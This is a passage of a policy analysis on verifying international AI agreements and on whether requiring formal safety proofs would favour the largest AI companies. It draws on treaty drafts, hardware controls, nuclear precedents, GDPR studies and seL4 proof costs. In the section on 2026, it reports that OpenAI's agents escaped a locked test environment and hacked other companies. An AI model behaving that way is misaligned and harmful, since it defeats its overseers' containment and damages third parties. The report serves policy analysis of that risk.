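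### Six ways to detect a violation

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which programs the chips ran | Inspectors may not trust the chips' suppliers |
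| Taps on the network between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computing than the owner declared | Researchers have yet to solve some technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
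| National intelligence work | Hidden data centres and secret plans | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers can work well together. If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance of all six missing it would be 1 in 64. But a state could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by giving the work to a few very loyal people.

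The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

People may matter even more than technology in verifying compliance with a proof requirement. A whistleblower could reveal that a program's developers had knowingly left a danger out of the world model. Chips, taps and sensors couldn't detect that, although they could confirm that a data centre ran the certified program.

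### Chips that report and chips that refuse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how states could use flexHEG devices in international agreements. In a verification-based agreement, the chips would report what they had done but would not block anything. A state that broke the rules or stopped reporting would face retaliation, and others would probably stop complying too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden work. If a treaty required proof of safety, chips under the first kind of agreement would report that they had run an uncertified program, while chips under the second would not run it.

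No state could suddenly leave a ruleset-based agreement, because it couldn't change the rules in its chips on its own. It could still make unrestricted chips, but other states would have time to respond. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign each change to the rules. If the members couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the expiring ones, so no single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

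Under these voting rules, if researchers found that the agreed safety specification omitted a dangerous use of AI, a government that benefited from the omission could block the correction. The other governments could then only extend the faulty specification or let the chips stop. Aarne and Petrie recognise that when every member must agree to a new rule, the member most willing to accept risk effectively sets the standard.

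They also worry that a state could secretly learn how to disable the restrictions on its own chips while those on its rivals' chips still worked. To reduce the danger of hidden weaknesses, two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. This might raise the cost of the controls from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost, and the blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted.

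Whether a state stays in an agreement depends on what it expects to gain by breaking it first. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and both losing and a catastrophe at 0. If it breaks the agreement, the race resumes with a probability c of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Breaking the agreement is then worth (1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5, which is less than 1, the value of staying in, if c is above about 11 per cent. Similarly, in Aarne and Petrie's model, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

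The result depends on the assumptions. If the government valued winning at 3, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 56 per cent for it to lose by breaking the agreement. But if its rival could respond fast enough to cut the chance of winning to half, a government that valued winning at 1.5 would lose by breaking the agreement even with no risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable in most cases, because the other side can abandon its own restrictions as soon as it detects a violation. They would prefer chips that refuse forbidden work if a state could do decisive damage within hours, a scenario they considered implausible in 2025.

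The model also assumes that an agreement removes the major risks as long as both sides comply. A proof requirement with a weak specification might not remove them, and a state would then have less to lose by leaving the agreement.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues wrote, would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country.

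The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Developers could keep using existing models, including some above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only about a week to reach 10²², the threshold for approval. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore go unnoticed long enough to complete a training run that required approval, but not one close to the ban.

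The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, which would soon weaken any fixed limit on computation. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical.

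The draft does not make proof a condition for resuming development. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but their suggested conditions include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. States would have to judge whether the evidence met these conditions, and those that wanted to resume at different times could disagree. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also finds that it is still unclear what should trigger relaxing such limits.

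A proof requirement could give the halt a more definite end. The parties could agree to allow any system that came with a machine-checked proof that it meets an agreed specification, and each could run the checker itself. But nobody has a specification of safe superintelligence, so this condition might keep the halt in place indefinitely. A government eager to end the halt would also have a reason to push for a specification that is easy to meet.

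The draft focuses on training partly because controlling how people run finished models would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them, so that inspectors don't have to watch every use. A treaty that required proof before deployment would need some of the monitoring they hope to avoid.

### What AI companies and governments asked for in 2026

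On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

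The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Such tools would check the speed of development, not prove that any system is safe. IFP has since recommended that American officials use their AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

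In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace because AI was speeding up AI research and because the OpenAI agents' behaviour could have been catastrophic in a more capable system. He proposed three steps, which were to place independent evaluators inside each company, set common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing. Neither plan includes formal proof among its main demands. Amodei also considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he would be unlikely to support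 a proof requirement that stopped or paused it.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration the French presidency published on 9 November, also has government signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Britain, Google and Meta are not on the list, although the declaration remains open to new signatories.

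*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that participants in President Macron's Paris talks supported independent public assessments, faster incident alerts and accountability for developers. None of these commitments requires proof of safety, although some signatories know the idea, including LawZero, a civil society group that Yoshua Bengio founded.

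The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have taken only small steps together. In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

China might also refuse a deal that the United States wanted. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement on pacing that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A proof requirement could make China more reluctant. If nobody could prove general-purpose models safe, the rule might preserve the American lead. If AI systems became good enough to find the proofs, the country with the best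 AI would probably comply first and pull further ahead.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that leading states could share their models on chips that prevent copying, or give other states a veto over new kinds of training. Leading states would prefer to promise only that they won't build weapons that threaten others. Countries that are behind have a reason to demand more than that while they still have the military and economic power to bargain.

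### How far nuclear arms control is a precedent

Supporters of an AI treaty often note that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without trusting each other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter Amodo, argues that verification technology made this possible and could do the same for AI. Baker and colleagues write that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed rivals towards cooperation fairly quickly, and that a serious AI incident might too. They also suggest letting inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

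New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, works best as a precedent for a limit on computation. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to check the numbers. AI chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count. But New START gives little support for making proof a treaty obligation, because it didn't require either country to prove that its missiles were safe, and the two governments never had to agree on a formal definition of safety.

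Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. The computation needed to train a given model may fall by two-thirds each year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Someone who steals a model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium, and run the copies on ordinary-looking servers in several countries.

Nuclear arms control and AI have similar problems with secrecy. Inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how to build one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method for comparing a warhead with a trusted reference without revealing its design. Their method establishes that two objects match, as a hash does for AI programs, but not that either object is safe.

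The nuclear record is less encouraging than it was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START expired in February without a successor, and that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal obstructed efforts to extend New START. Good inspection methods couldn't keep governments in an agreement they no longer wanted. Chips designed to block forbidden work might at least slow a country's exit from an AI treaty, since it would first have to build or modify many chips.

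Perry World House doubts that the old treaty-based approach would work among three major nuclear powers, but sees more room for agreement on how AI and nuclear weapons interact. A proof might be useful there because the specification could be narrow. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Engineers could try to prove that the software in a launch system never sends a launch order without authorisation from two people. Each government might want the other to meet that specification, but each would also have to let its rival confirm that the proven software was running in some of its most secret machines.

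## Whether a proof requirement would favour the largest companies

Under a treaty, the country with the best AI would probably find the required proofs first and pull further ahead. Critics of AI regulation expect the same to happen among companies. Much of the cost of a proof is the same for small and large companies. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the meetings where the specifications are written, and they may own the AI systems that are best at finding proofs. Economists call such an obstacle to new competitors a barrier to entry.

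### A $50 million proof

Suppose proving an AI system safe costs $50 million. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the proof, while a company with $100 million would spend 50 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent profit margin before this cost, the large company's profit falls from $20 billion to $19.95 billion. The small company's $20 million profit becomes a $30 million loss, so it would probably close or never start.

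Legislators could change this result. Suppose $20 million of the cost goes to writing the specification and world model, $20 million to finding the proof, and $10 million to expert review. The government could spare companies the first expense by publishing a specification and world model for everyone to use, and reduce the second by funding free proof tools. It could also set a capability threshold so that only powerful systems need a proof.

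| Rule | Small company pays | Share of its revenue | Its yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof required, no help | $50 million | 50 per cent | −$30 million |
| Public specification and world model | $30 million | 30 per cent | −$10 million |
| Free proof tools as well | $10 million | 10 per cent | $10 million |
| Threshold that exempts its system | Nothing | 0 per cent | $20 million |

With public specifications and free tools, the small company could stay in business, though it would still pay 1,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. Waiving the review fee alone would leave it with a $20 million loss. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about drug approval, where the main expense is the testing done before the regulator's decision.

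A capability threshold helps a small company only while its system stays below the threshold. Many laws and proposals, including Anthropic's framework for mandatory testing, therefore also exempt smaller companies. Such an exemption is harder to defend in a proof requirement, because a small company's system can be as dangerous as a large company's.

An exemption by size can also discourage growth. If the $50 million duty began at $500 million in revenue, a company with $499 million in revenue would keep a profit of $99.8 million. At $500 million it would keep only $50 million, and it would need about $749 million in revenue to match its earlier profit.

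### The labour behind seL4

The proof that people wrote for the operating-system kernel seL4 was expensive, but the next one could be much cheaper. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while proving that it met its specification took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The researchers estimated that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 6 person-years for the proof and 8 in total. The cost per line of code would fall from $362 to $127.

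seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. At $362 a line, the kernel and its proof cost a little over $3 million. The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. People often quote an older total of about 25 person-years, and one article concluded that verified software costs 25 times as much to develop as software with no testing. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list rejected that conclusion and recommended the 2014 figures instead. They imply that the verified kernel took about 10 times as much work as the kernel alone, and that a second one would take about 4 times as much.

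These figures support both sides of the argument about competition. If the first company to prove its system safe keeps its tools private, every newcomer has to build its own, but if the tools are public, as seL4's are, newcomers can avoid much of that work. An established company also has an advantage when the rules become stricter. Once Klein and colleagues had proved that the kernel met its specification, they needed only about 4 more person-years to prove that it protects data from tampering and leaks. A newcomer would have to complete both proofs.

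AI has made proofs of precise statements very cheap. A small company could rent an AI system from a larger competitor to write its proofs, without trusting the competitor's work. But the small company might have to show the competitor its code, and the competitor could keep its strongest model for its own use. AI has done less to reduce the cost of establishing that a world model is right, so that cost could become the main barrier for newcomers.

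### Companies that help to write their own rules

Regulatory capture could raise that barrier further. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which approved no new major carriers in 40 years. The board could reject an airline because it thought the public didn't need another one. If the law accepted any valid proof, officials could not refuse a newcomer for that reason.

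Established companies could still influence what newcomers have to prove. Suppose the largest maker of DNA printers persuades a committee to require a security chip that only it produces. A newcomer's printer may refuse the same dangerous sequences, but the newcomer can't prove that the printer contains the chip, so the checker will correctly reject the application. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring specifications to describe results, such as which sequences a printer must refuse, instead of particular equipment.

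Several critics already suspect the leading AI companies of seeking rules that would protect them. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and has invested in Anthropic, warned that the regulations Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Others, including Noah (2026) in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, want regulation but don't want those companies to design it. None of these critics is discussing formal proof, but their objection would apply more strongly to it because few outsiders can read a formal specification.

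Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, rejects the accusation that the rules his company proposes favour the largest companies. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most advanced models. He also thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power whatever the rules are.

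According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that they are spared by exemptions such as the $500 million revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws. An exempt company might still face costs if, for example, its larger customers demanded the same safety documents from all their suppliers. Under a proof requirement, a hospital might refuse to buy any system without a certificate, even if the law allowed the purchase.

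Regulators may also find a concentrated industry easier to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems like the one for drugs may work partly because an agency can keep track of the companies involved. They stress that this is unproven. If they are right, a regulator would have a reason to tolerate high barriers to entry even without pressure from the companies that benefit.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

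The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, offers some evidence about the effect of costly rules on competition. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

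| Change since before the GDPR | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | Down 15 per cent | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | Up 17 per cent | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | Down 24 per cent | Down 6 per cent |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | Up 25.3 per cent | Up 6.3 per cent |

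Concentration rose mainly because Google and Facebook gained market share. The later recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020 and websites may have stopped worrying about the law. A proof requirement enforced by chips would not weaken in this way. The study also had no clean comparison group, so its figures for the first week are more reliable than those for the end of the year.

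Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers because the suppliers offered better products or seemed more likely to obey the law. Formal proof could reduce the second advantage, because customers could rely on a small supplier's proof as much as on Google's if both proofs used the same specification and world model.

The evidence on new products is more worrying. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that new arrivals fell by half. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, which suggests that the law kept out more than just apps nobody wanted.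 The remaining apps were less intrusive, which was one of the law's aims. The researchers estimate that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, so it is a better guide to a proof requirement for all AI than to one for a few powerful models. Astral Codex Ten draws a similar distinction between rules for the largest developers and rules for everyone who uses AI. A 2024 Colorado law of the second kind required yearly assessments from organisations, such as schools and hospitals, that use AI to make decisions. Astral Codex Ten predicts that rules like this will stop some start-ups and leave some markets to a single company with good lawyers.

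### Training costs that already keep newcomers out

The cost of a proof may matter little at the frontier, because few companies can afford to compete there anyway. Astral Codex Ten estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. A $50 million proof would add between 0.07 and 0.2 per cent to that, so it would not deter anyone who could pay for the training. Even a $5 billion proof would add only 7 to 20 per cent.

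But a proof could cost far more than the safety tests that Astral Codex Ten estimated at about $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. If nobody can prove a frontier model safe, the rule would stop the largest developers first. Smaller companies whose models fell below a capability threshold would then gain customers, which is the opposite of what critics of regulatory capture fear. The largest companies would regain the advantage if they were later the first to find a proof.

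A proof requirement could harm companies that avoid the high cost of training by adapting someone else's model. If a start-up spends $2 million adapting a downloaded model, a $50 million proof would cost 25 times as much as the rest of its development.

### Models that anyone can download and change

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter supporting them, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition, lower prices and give customers more control. They ask legislators to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad.

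The signatories include large companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also joined, even though most of their models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. Some signatories would profit directly from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. Carpenter and Ezell also list Microsoft among those who have proposed licensing for advanced AI, so a company can support licensing and open weights at different times.

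Retraining would invalidate a proof about the model itself, so the original developer could at best supply one for the version it released. The developers of the seL4 kernel have a milder form of this problem, because they must redo every proof that a change affects. Small improvements that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Their software can identify which parts of the proof need work, but retraining can change billions of weights at once, which might leave none of the old proof usable.

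Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a volunteer or small company that wanted to run a modified version of an AI system on powerful hardware would have to find a new safety proof or wait for a richer organisation to find one.

Checking actions instead of models would spare small developers most of this expense. Suppose people make 10,000 modified versions of an open model, and AI systems might control 20 kinds of dangerous machine. Proving every version safe at $50 million each would cost $500 billion. If a verified gate for each kind of machine also cost $50 million, the gates would cost $1 billion in total, and every version could use them. The machine makers would pay for the gates, so small manufacturers might need a public design. Each action would still need its own proof, but an AI system could write it.

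This arrangement fits a principle that Slater (2026) draws from recent technology laws in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, which is that people's legal duties should match what they know and control. He argues that many proposals wrongly assume one company controls a product after its release. California's 2025 law on age checks, for example, required operating systems to collect users' ages when they set up an account. But some versions of Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts, and volunteers maintain them. After open-source developers objected, legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it.

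A proof requirement could not simply copy that exemption, because a company could then avoid the rule by giving a dangerous model away. Slater does not ask for a general exemption either. He warns that open-source developers need technical and legal expertise to win such changes, and they would need even more to challenge a formal specification.

The open-weight letter admits that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. A gate on a DNA printer would not require tracing them, but it would not stop someone from using a modified model to do harm without a gated machine.
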